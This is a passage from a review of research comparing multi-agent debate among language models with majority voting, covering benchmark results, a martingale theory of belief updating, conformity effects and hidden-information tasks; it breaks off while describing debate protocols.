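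*When Debate Helps* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent positive result. With Qwen3-4B, a small model, ordinary debate among four agents averaged 74.8% over eight sets of questions, while a vote over 20 answers at a matched budget averaged 71.6%. Most of the lead came from one set of 60 questions on morality, where debate scored 50% and the vote 30%. Without that set, the lead shrinks from 3.2 points to 0.8.

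### Choosing which questions to debate

If debate helps on some questions and hurts on others, a system could vote by default and hold a debate only where it is likely to help. Hu and colleagues tested how well this can work. They ran Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3 8B on 300 questions from MuSiQue and 150 from GSM8K, and compared a single answer, a vote over three answers and a debate. In the debate, two agents each wrote an answer, a rebuttal and a closing statement, and then a moderator decided.

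Debate was the best of the three methods in only one of the four combinations, Llama on MuSiQue, where it scored 43.7% and the vote scored 40.3%. On GSM8K, Llama scored 60.7% with debate and 83.3% with the vote. Each debater had 192 tokens for its first solution, compared with 320 for each answer in the vote, so the limit may have cut off some of the debaters' working.

An oracle that picked a method with the right answer whenever there was one would have scored 57.7% with Llama on MuSiQue, 14 points above the best single method. For Ministral, the gap was 13.7 points. No real system could close the whole gap, because part of it is luck. Two runs of the same vote would also disagree on some questions, and an oracle would pick whichever run happened to be right.

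The easiest way to tell where debate might help is to check how far the three sampled answers agree. The results for Llama on MuSiQue were as follows.

| The three answers | Questions | Vote right | Debate right | Debate fixed an error | Debate caused an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 127 | 52% | 51% | 17 | 18 |
| Two the same | 99 | 43% | 40% | 14 | 17 |
| All different | 74 | 16% | 35% | 16 | 2 |

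Debate caused very few errors when all three answers differed, as one would expect when the vote was mostly wrong already. But at least two answers agreed on 31 of the 47 questions where debate fixed an error, and when at least two answers agreed, debate caused about as many errors as it fixed. The paper's abstract describes those 31 votes as unanimous, though only 17 were. Ministral showed the same pattern more weakly, with debate fixing 14 errors and causing 9 when its answers all differed.

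Hu and colleagues conclude that disagreement shows where debate is safe but not where it is needed. A rule that uses debate only when all three answers differ beat the best single method by 1.3 points for Llama and 1.7 for Ministral. These improvements were 11% and 19% of what an oracle choosing between the vote and debate would have gained, and neither was distinguishable from zero.

They also asked Llama to name one reason its answer might be wrong and then decide whether to keep the answer. On the 127 questions with unanimous votes, it changed its answer every time, including the 66 times it had been right. The request may have pushed Llama towards changing, so the result is weak evidence about its judgment, but the test was useless for choosing questions.

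Hu and colleagues did not test the rule against spending the same money on more samples. The rule sends a quarter of Llama's questions to debate, which at their prices brings the average cost to about 1.6 times that of the three-answer vote. The same money would buy almost two more samples for every question, or several more for the questions where the first three disagree. When all three answers differ, the vote has no majority, so more samples might help just as debate did.

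### Why the studies disagree

Four of the studies ran Du and colleagues' format, or a close copy, on MMLU-Pro, so their results can stand side by side.

| Study | Model | Vote (%) | Debate (%) | Debate's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *M3MAD-Bench* | Llama 3.1 8B | 47.6 | 53.2 | +5.6 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 47.5 | 36.6 | −10.9 |
| Wunderlich and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B | 68.7 | 70.0 | +1.3 |
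| Zhang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B | 53.3 | 57.1 | +3.9 |
| *M3MAD-Bench* | GPT-4o-mini | 66.4 | 68.0 | +1.6 |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 66.3 | 62.8 | −3.5 |
| Ferreira and colleagues | Average of 23 models | 62.8 | 60.8 | −2.0 |

The same small Llama model gained almost six points from debate in one study and lost eleven in another. No general property of debate can explain this, since the model, the benchmark and the basic procedure were the same. Even the baseline, a single chain of thought from Llama 3.1 70B, scored 64.3% for Wunderlich and colleagues and 53.9% for Zhang and colleagues, a gap much larger than the differences between the methods.

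Prompts probably account for much of the deficit. When Zhang and colleagues added the step-by-step instruction, GPT-4o-mini's debate score on MMLU-Pro rose from 62.8% to 65.3%, which cuts the deficit in the table from 3.5 points to 1.0. They published that check only for GPT-4o-mini, so we don't know how much the instruction would have changed the Llama results.

Answer extraction, the step in which software turns a model's text into a scorable answer, is another likely cause. Wunderlich and colleagues asked the model for its final choice and took the option to which it gave the highest probability, so no answers were lost to bad formatting. *M3MAD-Bench* uses a separate model to judge the answers. Ferreira and colleagues took the last answer in each response, because debaters often quote their peers before concluding, and a program that takes the first answer may credit a debater with a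 peer's. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, AgentVerse on Llama 3.1 8B scored 13% on MMLU, where guessing among four options would get 25%, and 5% on GSM8K, where one chain of thought got 80%. Bad reasoning alone would not bring a score below guessing, so the software probably failed to extract many of the answers.

How a study measures the resources used by debate and voting matters most when reading uses a large share of them. In experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, reading and thinking shared one context window, and the vote's advantage was largest in small windows and nearly vanished in large ones. They point out that Wunderlich and colleagues gave each agent its own context, where reading takes some time but leaves as much room for thinking. The choice of measure can therefore make debate look worse or better, but one that favors debate does not guarantee it a lead. Ferreira and colleagues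 used such a measure, matching only the number of answers, and debate still did no better than tie.

Question difficulty does not fully explain when debate beats a vote. Wunderlich and colleagues sorted their questions by how often a single chain of thought solved them. With 15 to 20 times the computation, accuracy rose from 94.4% to 96.6% on easy questions and from 8.4% to 17.4% on hard ones. These figures average over all their methods, so they show that extra computation helps more on hard questions, but not whether debate is the best way to use it. On GPQA, the hardest text set in *M3MAD-Bench*, debate scored below the vote with all five models, but on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, it scored above the vote with all five. Ferreira and colleagues also found no advantage for debate on GPQA.

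Newer models may be better at recognizing a good argument from a peer. Zhao and colleagues found that debate beat the vote with Qwen3-4B but not with the older Qwen2.5-3B. The older model's result fits Choi and colleagues' theory, summarized in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026), that discussion leaves accuracy unchanged on average. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and these two also differ in size.

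In Ferreira and colleagues' tables, debate beat the vote on GSM8K by four to seven points with each of the three Qwen3.5 models. That gap may not be evidence for debate, because the same models' votes scored below their single answers, which again suggests lost answers. Wunderlich and colleagues tested only models from 2024 that lack built-in reasoning, and none of these studies ran a matched comparison on a model near the 2026 frontier.

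## Why might discussion leave accuracy unchanged?

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) give the best-known explanation for why debate is about as accurate as voting in *Debate or Vote*. They separate a debate into two parts, collecting several answers and discussing them, and argue that almost all the benefit comes from collecting them. In their mathematical model, agents that read one another's answers sometimes move towards the right answer and sometimes away from it, and these movements cancel out on average.

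### How voting magnifies a small edge

Suppose a question has two possible answers and each voter is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. A panel of three has a right majority if all three are right (0.6³ = 21.6%) or exactly two are (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 43.2%), which adds up to 64.8%. Five voters reach 68.3% and nine reach 73.3%, as in the earlier example. For *N* voters whose accuracy *p* is above one half, Choi and colleagues prove that

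P(majority right) ≥ 1 − exp(−2*N*(*p* − ½)²).

The upper limit on the chance of a wrong majority therefore shrinks exponentially as the panel grows, at a rate that depends on the square of how far each voter's accuracy exceeds 50%. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority of a 100-voter panel is right at least 86.5% of the time. The bound is very loose for small panels. With nine such voters, it guarantees only 16.5% accuracy, while the true figure is 73.3%.

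When there are more than two options, let *K* be their number and *Δ* the gap between the probability of the right answer and that of the likeliest wrong one. Choi and colleagues' second bound is

P(vote right) ≥ 1 − exp(−*N*(*Δ*/√*K* − 1/√*N*)²), provided *N* > *K*/*Δ*².

If each agent has a 40% chance of choosing the right answer to a four-option question and a 30% chance of choosing the runner-up, this bound applies only to panels of more than 400 agents. It explains why voting works for large panels, but it does not apply to the five agents in the experiments.

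Samples drawn separately from one model are independent on any single question, but the correct answer's lead over the most likely wrong answer varies between questions. That lead is negative when the model's most likely answer is wrong. Errors shared by several models similarly limit the accuracy of panels of different models.

### Beliefs as counts

In Choi and colleagues' model of debate, each agent keeps a tally for every possible answer. An agent with a tally of 2 for the right answer and 1 for a wrong one gives the right answer two thirds of the time. The tallies *α* are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a set of probabilities. The agent draws a set of probabilities from this distribution, then uses them to draw its answer. Averaged over the sets it could draw, each answer's chance is its tally divided by the total.

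After each round, the agent adds one to the matching tally for every answer it reads:

*α*(new) = *α*(old) + *c*,

where *c* counts how many of those answers fall on each option.

Suppose the agent with tallies of 2 and 1 hears from one peer that has the same tallies.

| Peer's answer | Chance | Agent's new tallies | Agent's new belief in the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2/3 | 3 and 1 | 3/4 |
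| Wrong | 1/3 | 2 and 2 | 1/2 |

The agent's expected belief after the exchange is 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, the same as before. The peer is more likely to be right than wrong, but a wrong answer changes the agent's belief more than a right one does.

In general, if the agent's tallies add up to *S* and its belief in the right answer is *p*, its tally for that answer is *pS*. It then reads *n* answers from agents whose average belief is also *p*, so the expected number of right answers is *np*. Its expected new belief is (*pS* + *np*)/(*S* + *n*) = *p*. This makes the belief a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value always equals its current value. The same process appears in Pólya's urn, where a player repeatedly draws a colored ball and puts it back with another of the same color. The share of each color can end up almost anywhere, but its expected value never changes.

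The result requires that the answers an agent reads come from agents whose average belief equals its own. Identical agents meet this condition if they all read one another. They may not meet it in a ring, where each agent reads only its neighbors, because different agents see different answers. In a team of different models, a weak agent can gain on average from reading a strong one, and the strong agent can lose. Choi and colleagues show that the average belief of such a team still stays the same if all its agents read one another and have equally large tallies.

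### From the average agent to the final vote

The theorem is about an individual agent's belief, but most debates end in a vote. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the theorem as proof that debate cannot beat a majority vote in expectation, which is more than the theorem shows. The average accuracy of the voters does not determine the accuracy of their vote. If three voters are right 60% of the time on average, their majority can be right anywhere from 40% to 90% of the time. It is right 90% of the time when exactly two voters are right on 90% of questions and none are right on the rest. It is right 40% of the time when all three are right on 40% of questions and only one is right on the rest.

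Discussion affects which of these patterns occurs, because agents that read the same answers start to make the same mistakes. This happens in Choi and colleagues' own model when three agents each start with a tally of 2 for the right answer and 1 for the wrong one, then add all three answers, including their own, after every round. Their average belief in the right answer stays at 66.7%, but the accuracy of their vote falls from 74.1% before discussion to 72.4% after one round and 71.8% after two. If the tallies are reversed, so that each agent starts with a one-third chance of being right, the vote's accuracy rises from 25.9% to 27.6% and then 28.2%.

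Under this model, debate should therefore do slightly worse than a vote on questions that agents usually get right, and slightly better on questions they usually get wrong.

### Seven benchmarks

Choi and colleagues compared the two methods with five copies of Qwen2.5 7B and five of Llama 3.1 8B, both small open models. The tasks included professional medicine and formal logic questions from MMLU; HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage; and HH-RLHF, which asks which of two chatbot conversations people judged more helpful or less harmful. Each task had between 100 and 300 questions. The table compares a vote over the five independent answers with two rounds of debate in which every agent read all the others' answers. Choi and colleagues don't count the independent answers as a round, so the debate used 15 answers per question and the vote used five.

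| Task | Qwen vote (%) | Qwen debate (%) | Llama vote (%) | Llama debate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 99.0 | 76.0 | 89.0 | 82.0 |
| GSM8K | 94.0 | 88.7 | 87.3 | 79.3 |
| Professional medicine | 79.4 | 80.5 | 82.0 | 78.7 |
| Formal logic | 54.0 | 55.6 | 51.6 | 52.4 |
| HellaSwag | 80.3 | 80.3 | 69.3 | 67.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 83.0 | 85.7 | 78.0 | 72.7 |
| HH-RLHF | 48.7 | 49.7 | 49.7 | 52.3 |
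| Average | 76.9 | 73.8 | 72.4 | 69.3 |

The vote beats debate by an average of 3.1 points with each model. With Qwen, the lead comes from arithmetic, where debate scored 23 points below the vote. Without that task, debate is ahead by 0.2 points. With Llama, the vote leads on five of the seven tasks, and still leads by 2.5 points without arithmetic.

Debate came out ahead with both models on only two tasks, formal logic and HH-RLHF, which are also the only two where a single answer was right less than half the time. The counting model predicts this pattern, although the leads on formal logic were only one or two questions. Zhu and colleagues reran the comparison with the same two models but with five agents and five rounds, and their results give some further support. The vote was ahead on most of their eight test sets, but debate led with both models on the two hardest, formal logic and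 GPQA. Across 62 datasets, they also found that debate tended to help more where the model's accuracy was lower.

Choi and colleagues tested the martingale prediction more directly by tracking the average accuracy of individual agents, before any vote, over five rounds. This average barely changed on several tasks. For example, Qwen's agents averaged 79.0% on HellaSwag in round one and 78.7% in round five. On formal logic, however, their average fell from 49.4% to 40.5%.

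The starting point of these curves matters more. Round one seems to come after the agents first exchange answers, since Qwen's agents averaged only 54.0% on arithmetic in that round, compared with 81.4% for independent answers. On GSM8K the figures were 77.4% and 87.1%. If so, most of the drop in accuracy happened in the first exchange, where the theory predicts no change, and accuracy levelled off afterwards. Such a large drop on simple arithmetic may partly reflect answers that were cut off or misformatted, because the agents had only 512 tokens to respond to their peers' solutions and give a final answer in the required format.

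Choi and colleagues also show that the way answers are extracted can change which method scores higher. When they scored Qwen's GSM8K answers with the extraction program from Du and colleagues' original work, debate scored 75.3% and the vote 67.0%. When they asked for answers in a standard format, the vote scored 94.0% and debate 88.7%. This casts doubt on some early gains from debate and calls for caution about the 23-point gap on arithmetic.

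A smaller test avoids the problem of the starting point. The researchers took the agents' answers to formal logic questions at a given round and ran the next round five times. In six comparisons, average accuracy changed by between −0.5 and +2.3 percentage points. This is the best direct evidence for the martingale, but it covers only one task and one debate layout, a ring, where the theorem's condition may not hold.

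Voting and debate also score about the same with larger models. With three GPT-4 agents, the vote and a one-round debate scored within a point of each other on all four tasks tested. With Qwen2.5 32B, the vote scored 94.3% on GSM8K and a two-round debate scored 94.0%.

### Holding on to right answers

If helpful and harmful changes cancel out, blocking the harmful ones should make debate more accurate. Choi and colleagues first tested this by using an answer key to lock in any correct answer an agent gave for the remaining rounds. Over five rounds, Qwen's average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.9%, compared with 76.9% for a plain vote. Some of this gain is luck, since an agent that keeps guessing will eventually reach the right option and be locked in.

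They then tried two rules that use the majority's answer in place of the answer key. Under Conformist, an agent keeps its answer if it matches the previous round's majority. Under Follower, an agent adopts the majority's answer with 30% probability and otherwise answers afresh. After five rounds, average accuracy was 75.2% with Conformist and 75.8% with Follower, better than ordinary debate but below majority voting. Nearly all of the improvement came from arithmetic and GSM8K, the two tasks where debate had lowered accuracy most. The rules seem to have worked by limiting the effects of discussion, which fits the theory but gives little reason to use debate.

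### Counting answers and weighing arguments

The main weakness of the theory is that its agents only count answers, so a careless guess carries as much weight as a flawless derivation. The case for debate is that an agent can read two solutions and notice which one contains the mistake. Because the theory leaves out this ability, it cannot show that debate is useless.

The result in the earlier example depends on the agent giving right and wrong answers equal weight. Suppose instead that right answers tend to come with better arguments, so the agent adds two to its tally for a right answer and one for a wrong answer. Its belief in the right answer then goes from 2/3 to 4/5 with probability 2/3 and to 1/2 with probability 1/3, for an average of 70%. This belief is no longer a martingale, because it rises on average each round.

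Later papers formalize versions of this idea. Zhu and colleagues prove that belief in the correct answer rises on average if agents weight each answer by its author's stated confidence, provided that confident answers are right more often. They acknowledge that the original model reduces belief updates to counting and leaves out what a model might work out for itself. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds a term for an agent's own critique of the discussion, so that belief rises if the critique supports the correct answer and falls if it supports a wrong one. None of these results establishes that models weigh arguments well. Experiments have to test whether they do, and the theorem describes what happens if they don't.

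Some evidence suggests that agents do more than count one another's answers. In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, Pokharel and Dantu (2026) had three agents diagnose diseases from symptoms, giving a probability for each candidate and revising it over five rounds. If agents merely averaged one another's stated beliefs, none could become more confident in the right diagnosis than the most confident agent was at the start, but some did. Pokharel and Dantu explain this with a hidden "anchor", an internal belief that keeps pulling each agent whatever its peers say. A model of debate that included anchors predicted unseen debates far better than averaging did for Llama 3.1 70B, but much worse than averaging for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI.

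This study covers only ten cases, and it doesn't contradict Choi and colleagues. In the counting model, too, a single agent's belief can rise above every starting value, as in the example, where it rose from 2/3 to 3/4. Only the average over many debates must stay the same. The anchors suggest that some models reconsider the question instead of adding up votes, but an anchor can correspond to a wrong answer as easily as a right one.

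The result from Ferreira and colleagues' mixed teams is harder to explain with the counting model. The teams already mostly got the tasks right, so the model would normally predict a small loss, but their vote improved by 2.6 points after the first exchange. A second attempt may account for some of the gain.

The theory also assumes a fixed list of possible answers. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) points out that creative tasks have no such list and that judges score quality on a continuous scale, so the martingale result may not apply. Debate could therefore help with writing, but this argument doesn't show that it does. When Choi and colleagues had Qwen agents summarize 30 news articles, the scores hardly changed from round to round.

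### Shared misconceptions

Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, start from a different account of how agents read one another, and reach a more pessimistic conclusion. In their model, an agent tries to infer the underlying idea, or "concept", that best explains both the question and the answers it has read. The weight it gives to a concept *θ* is proportional to

P(*θ*) × P(question | *θ*) × P(answer 1 | *θ*) × … × P(answer *n* | *θ*).

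The factors multiply, so repeated answers quickly outweigh everything else. Suppose that, given only the question, an agent's odds are 10 to 1 for the true concept over a misconception, and that a certain wrong answer is twice as likely under the misconception as under the true concept. After the agent sees that answer once, the odds are still 5 to 1 for the true concept, but after five copies they are 32 to 10 for the misconception.

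Estornell and Liu prove that as the number of identical agents grows, the concept they favor stops changing from one round to the next. They also prove that the more agents share a misconception, the lower the expected accuracy at the end of the debate. The agents in this model mistakenly treat five copies of an answer as five separate pieces of evidence. If the copies come from one model with one blind spot, they provide little more evidence than a single copy.

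The two theories make different predictions about individual agents. If five agents are each right 60% of the time on a two-option question, Choi and colleagues' model predicts that they will still be right 60% of the time on average after debating. If they instead all adopt the initial majority's answer, as Estornell and Liu's results suggest for large groups, each will be right 68.3% of the time. But a vote before the debate would also have been right 68.3% of the time, so debate doesn't make the team more accurate under either theory.

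To test whether models echo the majority, Estornell and Liu picked an answer at random and planted it in some of 11 peer responses, with a different answer in the rest. The more peer responses contained the chosen answer, the more likely a model was to give it. Following a majority is often sensible, but here the majority carried no information because the experimenters had chosen its answer at random.

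They propose three remedies: pass on only the responses that differ most from one another, drop those least relevant to the question, and have a model find and correct misconceptions before the next round. With six GPT-3.5 agents and ten rounds, these together raised debate's accuracy from 74% to 79% on MMLU and from 88% to 93% on arithmetic. But they did not compare debate with voting. Ordinary debate had already improved arithmetic accuracy from 53% to 88%, and a vote might have achieved much of that gain, since wrong answers to arithmetic problems tend to differ from one another.

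Under the same mathematics, debate can also improve accuracy. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* describes a 2025 theory, by a different Hu and colleagues from those who tested when to debate, in which agents also infer a hidden concept. If at least one initial answer fits the true concept better than any false one, reading it raises the expected accuracy of the next round, and under further conditions debate beats the initial vote. This "correct seed" must be recognizable as well as correct. In the earlier example, the question favored the truth by 10 to 1, and one strong correct argument could restore that lead, but only if the agents gave it more weight than five repetitions of the error.

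### Breaking the martingale curse

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Martingale Curse*, argue that debate is worthwhile precisely when most agents share an error. They took questions from six benchmarks, keeping those that a single agent answered correctly at most once in five attempts. On these questions, a five-agent vote averaged 14.0% accuracy and ordinary debate averaged 22.1%.

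They present this as refuting the claim that debate is unnecessary, but much of the result comes from how the questions were selected, as it did with Liang and colleagues' trick questions. Even the counting model predicts some advantage for debate on these questions, and a user without the answer key could not pick them out. When Liu and colleagues ran a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, on the same questions, a single agent averaged 52.8%, above both the vote (43.3%) and ordinary debate (47.5%).

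Their own method, AceMAD, looks for a lone agent that is right when the rest are wrong. Each agent states its belief and also predicts the average belief of its peers. Someone who knows the right answer to a trick question may also know that others will fall for the trick, whereas those who fall for it tend to expect agreement. An agent's score is

*s* = 1 − (sum of squared errors in its prediction),

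and each round multiplies the agent's weight by exp(2*s*). The final decision uses the squares of these weights.

Four agents might give one answer with 100% confidence and predict that every other agent will agree, while a fifth gives a different answer with 100% confidence and predicts that no other agent will agree. Each of the four predicts 100% agreement, but 75% of its peers agree, so it scores 0.875. The fifth scores 1. After two rounds, the fifth agent has 2.7 times the weight of each of the others. After three, it has 4.5 times the weight and outvotes the other four combined.

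This calculation does not depend on which answer is right. A stubborn agent with a wrong answer would win in the same way if it knew that the others disagreed. Liu and colleagues prove that belief drifts towards the truth by assuming that the agent with the right answer is also the better forecaster. This assumption may hold for trick questions, but they tested the method only on questions chosen for their difficulty, where a dissenter is unusually likely to be right.

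With GPT-4o-mini, three rounds of AceMAD averaged 43.3% on these questions, compared with 28.6% for ordinary debate and 19.0% for the vote in the same set of runs. (The paper reports 49.9%, but AceMAD's six scores average 43.3%.) The gain is large but unstable, since with Qwen3-235B, accuracy on the medical questions fell from 69.7% after two rounds to 27.1% after three.

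## Why do agents abandon right answers, and can a better protocol prevent it?

Agents are most likely to abandon a right answer when none of their peers share it. Asking them to value correctness over agreement has not fixed this. Among the better-known remedies, only a collaborative form of debate has beaten a vote with the same budget, and its clearest win came on one task with one pair of models.

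### Right answers that lose to the group

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) tested Du and colleagues' debate format with every possible team of three agents drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Alone, these models scored 82.6%, 55.6% and 34.0% on MMLU, so many teams combined strong and weak members. Each team answered 100 questions from each of three benchmarks, with five repetitions. The agents first answered independently, then debated for two rounds. Wynn and colleagues compared the vote after the debate with a vote over the three initial answers.

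Debate lowered accuracy in 21 of the 30 comparisons (all ten teams on CommonsenseQA, seven on MMLU and four on GSM8K). The debate used nine answers and the vote only three, so a vote over nine would probably have been even harder to beat. The table gives the change in accuracy, in points, for six of the teams.

| Team | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | −0.8 | +0.8 | +0.4 |
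| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Llama | −0.8 | −1.6 | +1.0 |
| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Mistral | −2.2 | −2.0 | −0.4 |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | −8.0 | −8.2 | −6.8 |
| One GPT-4o-mini, two Mistral | −3.0 | −7.0 | −2.4 |
| One of each | −1.2 | +5.6 | +3.4 |

Three of these teams had two copies of a stronger model and one weaker model, and debate lowered their accuracy in eight of nine comparisons. But the losses with two copies of GPT-4o-mini are within the margin of error. The evidence that debate can lower accuracy even when the stronger model is in the majority comes mainly from the team of two Llamas and a Mistral, whose losses on MMLU and GSM8K are hard to attribute to chance. The team with one of each model gained 5.6 points on MMLU but reached only 63.4%, far below what GPT-4o-mini scored alone.

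Under the martingale argument, helpful and harmful changes of answer should cancel out, but Wynn and colleagues found that harmful changes outnumbered helpful ones. An agent was most likely to abandon a right answer when neither of the other two agreed with it.

Adopting the majority's answer is risky when an agent's peers are weaker than it is. Agents could not tell from the debate prompt whether this was the case, because it attributed the solutions to "other agents" without stating how often each was right.

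To test whether the agents were just being agreeable, Wynn and colleagues told them to maximize a payoff that was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They took the idea from studies in which paying survey respondents for correct answers reduced political bias. The new prompt did not significantly reduce harmful flips, and in many cases the number rose. This is a weak test of incentives because the models received nothing, but it shows that a prompt asking for correct answers may not produce them.

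### Peers, irrelevant text or a second attempt

An agent that changes its answer after reading its peers may be responding to their arguments, to a longer prompt, or to the request to answer again. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) uses two controls to separate these possibilities. In its debates, ten copies of one model answer a question and then revise their answers twice. Before each revision, every agent reads the other nine agents' answers and up to 140 tokens of reasoning from each. In one control, the agents read solutions to unrelated problems instead, and in the other, each agent revises its own answer without reading anyone else's. All three versions end with a vote among the ten agents.

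The problems came from GSM-Hard, which replaces the numbers in GSM8K with large, awkward ones, and from five difficult MMLU subjects, including college physics and formal logic.

| Model and test | One answer (%) | Debate (%) | Unrelated text (%) | Revising alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM-Hard | 25.6 | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 |
| Ministral 3 8B, GSM-Hard | 24.7 | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 |
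| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM-Hard | 19.7 | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, hard MMLU | 57.3 | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 |
| Ministral 3 8B, hard MMLU | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, hard MMLU | 46.0 | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 |

Agents did better revising alone than debating in all six comparisons, and better reading unrelated solutions than debating in five. Seeing their peers' solutions to the same problem added nothing to any benefit they got from another attempt. The unrelated solutions may have helped a little, for example by showing worked arithmetic in the required format.

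The published margins of error are too narrow for some of these gaps. Every test except Qwen on GSM-Hard used 100 questions with three runs, but the margins were calculated as if the three runs were 300 separate questions. Neither of Llama's gaps between debate and revising alone was statistically significant.

The most dramatic result is Ministral's on GSM-Hard, where debate scored 20.7%, compared with 48.3% for revising alone and 24.7% for a single answer. Debating agents that had a right answer lost it 70% of the time. *The Cost of Consensus* concludes that the long prompts disrupted the model's reasoning. Conformity can't be the main cause, because the debaters agreed with one another less than agents that revised alone, and they adopted their peers' most common answer only 26.5% of the time.

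A length limit may explain more of it. On GSM-Hard, agents could write at most 350 tokens per answer. The published token counts appear to cover only the last round. If so, Ministral's debaters averaged 338 tokens each, so many must have run out of room. Those that revised alone averaged 253. For the MMLU questions, the researchers had raised the limit to 1,024 tokens after pilot runs in which Ministral in particular often failed to give an answer in the required format. With the higher limit, its debates trailed revising alone by 3.3 points, compared with 27.6 on GSM-Hard. Unfinished answers therefore probably account for much of the 20.7%.

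Agents running the other two models did become more alike. On GSM-Hard, 83.5% of Qwen agents gave the most common answer after debate, compared with 73.0% after revising alone. Debate seemed to help the agents individually, since they corrected 18.8% of their wrong answers and abandoned only 6.9% of their right ones. But their vote was less accurate than the vote among agents that revised alone, probably because the debaters made the same mistakes more often.

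Llama's results on the MMLU questions are closer to the martingale prediction. Its agents abandoned 21.4% of their right answers and corrected 15.8% of their wrong ones. If about 45% of the answers were initially right, the agents lost roughly ten right answers and gained roughly nine per hundred.

Showing each agent fewer peers didn't solve the problem. On GSM-Hard, Qwen's agents adopted the most common peer answer 69.4% of the time with two peers and 73.4% with nine. Debate did not beat revising alone, whether agents saw two, four or nine peers.

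### Disagreement that changes no answers

Agents can also argue at length without any of them changing position. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* used 50 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions on politics and society. Each team had two or three agents, drawn from three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling. Before each reply, the experimenter told the agent to look for common ground, to be neutral, or to stress-test the other agent's position.

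The instructions strongly affected how much agents said they agreed with their peers' arguments. Depending on the team, agents reported strong agreement in 70.7% to 96.3% of friendly replies and 9.5% to 19.3% of hostile ones. But in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons, an agent ended the debate with the option it had chosen at the start. The switches were concentrated among agents that reported strong agreement with a peer's objection.

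After pushback, Qwen's agreement with its earlier written position fell from "completely agree" to "mostly agree" in 46 of 55 cases, but the probability it gave to its chosen option barely changed.

The experiment shows that telling agents to criticize one another can produce many objections while changing almost none of their answers. Because these questions have no right answers, it can't show whether the agents were right to hold firm. It also doesn't contradict the harmful flips that Wynn and colleagues found, because its models are newer and a political opinion, unlike a solution to a math problem, rarely contains a mistake that a peer can point out.

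### Facts that only one agent has

When every agent sees the same information, a vote can in principle do as well as a discussion. Social psychologists designed "hidden profile" tasks to study groups whose members have different information. In these tasks, the facts that all members share favor a wrong option, while facts that individual members hold privately favor the right one. Most members prefer the wrong option before discussion, so an immediate vote would usually select it.

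*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) includes a task in which four agents decide where to send people in an emergency. They all know that West City, across a bridge, has hotels with supplies, that East Town, beyond a tunnel, has shelter and volunteers, and that North Hill has only a school without privacy. Each agent also knows one of four private facts: the river is just below the bridge, a dam upstream is about to release water, a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and a massive fire is blocking the truck. The agents must combine these facts to rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves North Hill.

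Li and colleagues tested 15 models on 65 such tasks, without telling the agents that their information differed. After discussion, the agents chose correctly 30.1% of the time on average, while a single agent with all the facts was right 80.7% of the time. Discussion helped, since accuracy beforehand was between 8% and 22% depending on the model, but it recovered only part of what the group knew. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, at 67.1%, while GPT-5 Nano did not improve with discussion. Different prompts and longer discussions did not bring groups up to the single agent's accuracy, and larger groups did worse.

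People have the same difficulty. On three of the tasks, Li and colleagues found that discussion raised human accuracy from 12.5% to 38.5%, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 0.8% to 23.3%, compared with 73.3% when it had all the facts.

A more recent experiment suggests that the strongest models are much better at this. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of four agents discussed and then voted on a choice between two options in scenarios such as hiring, investing or buying property, with 400 episodes per model. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose the right option about 85% of the time. Groups built on the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. In the control condition, a single agent given all the facts was right nearly 100% of the time.

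Most agents in these experiments never had the right answer, so their failure differs from that of agents that abandon one. But in both cases, agents give too much weight to what the group already agrees on. Anthropic warns against treating this as a simple lack of independence. In another of its tests, agents had to notice that one of their sources was lying, and the danger was too much trust. Telling agents to trust their peers more would therefore help in tests with hidden facts but hurt in tests with a lying source.

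For a user who can put all the facts in one prompt, these results favor a single agent. Discussion is necessary only when the facts must be kept separate, for example because they are confidential or too long to fit in one context window.

### What each protocol rewards

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, blame the goals that debate protocols give to agents. In their model, two debaters give different answers to a yes-or-no question, with reasons. They then exchange messages, and a judge decides. Chen and colleagues compare three protocols, which differ in what a debater gains from its messages:

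- In competitive debate, each debater defends its own answer, and its reward is the probability that the judge chooses that answer.
- In consensus-seeking debate, both debaters' reward is the probability that they end up agreeing. Chen and colleagues put Du and colleagues' format in this group.
- In collaborative debate, a debater's reward is I(*Y*; *m* | *X₀*, earlier messages). This is the mutual information between its message *m* and the right answer *Y*, or how much the message reduces uncertainty about the answer for someone who already knows the initial answers *X₀* and everything said since.

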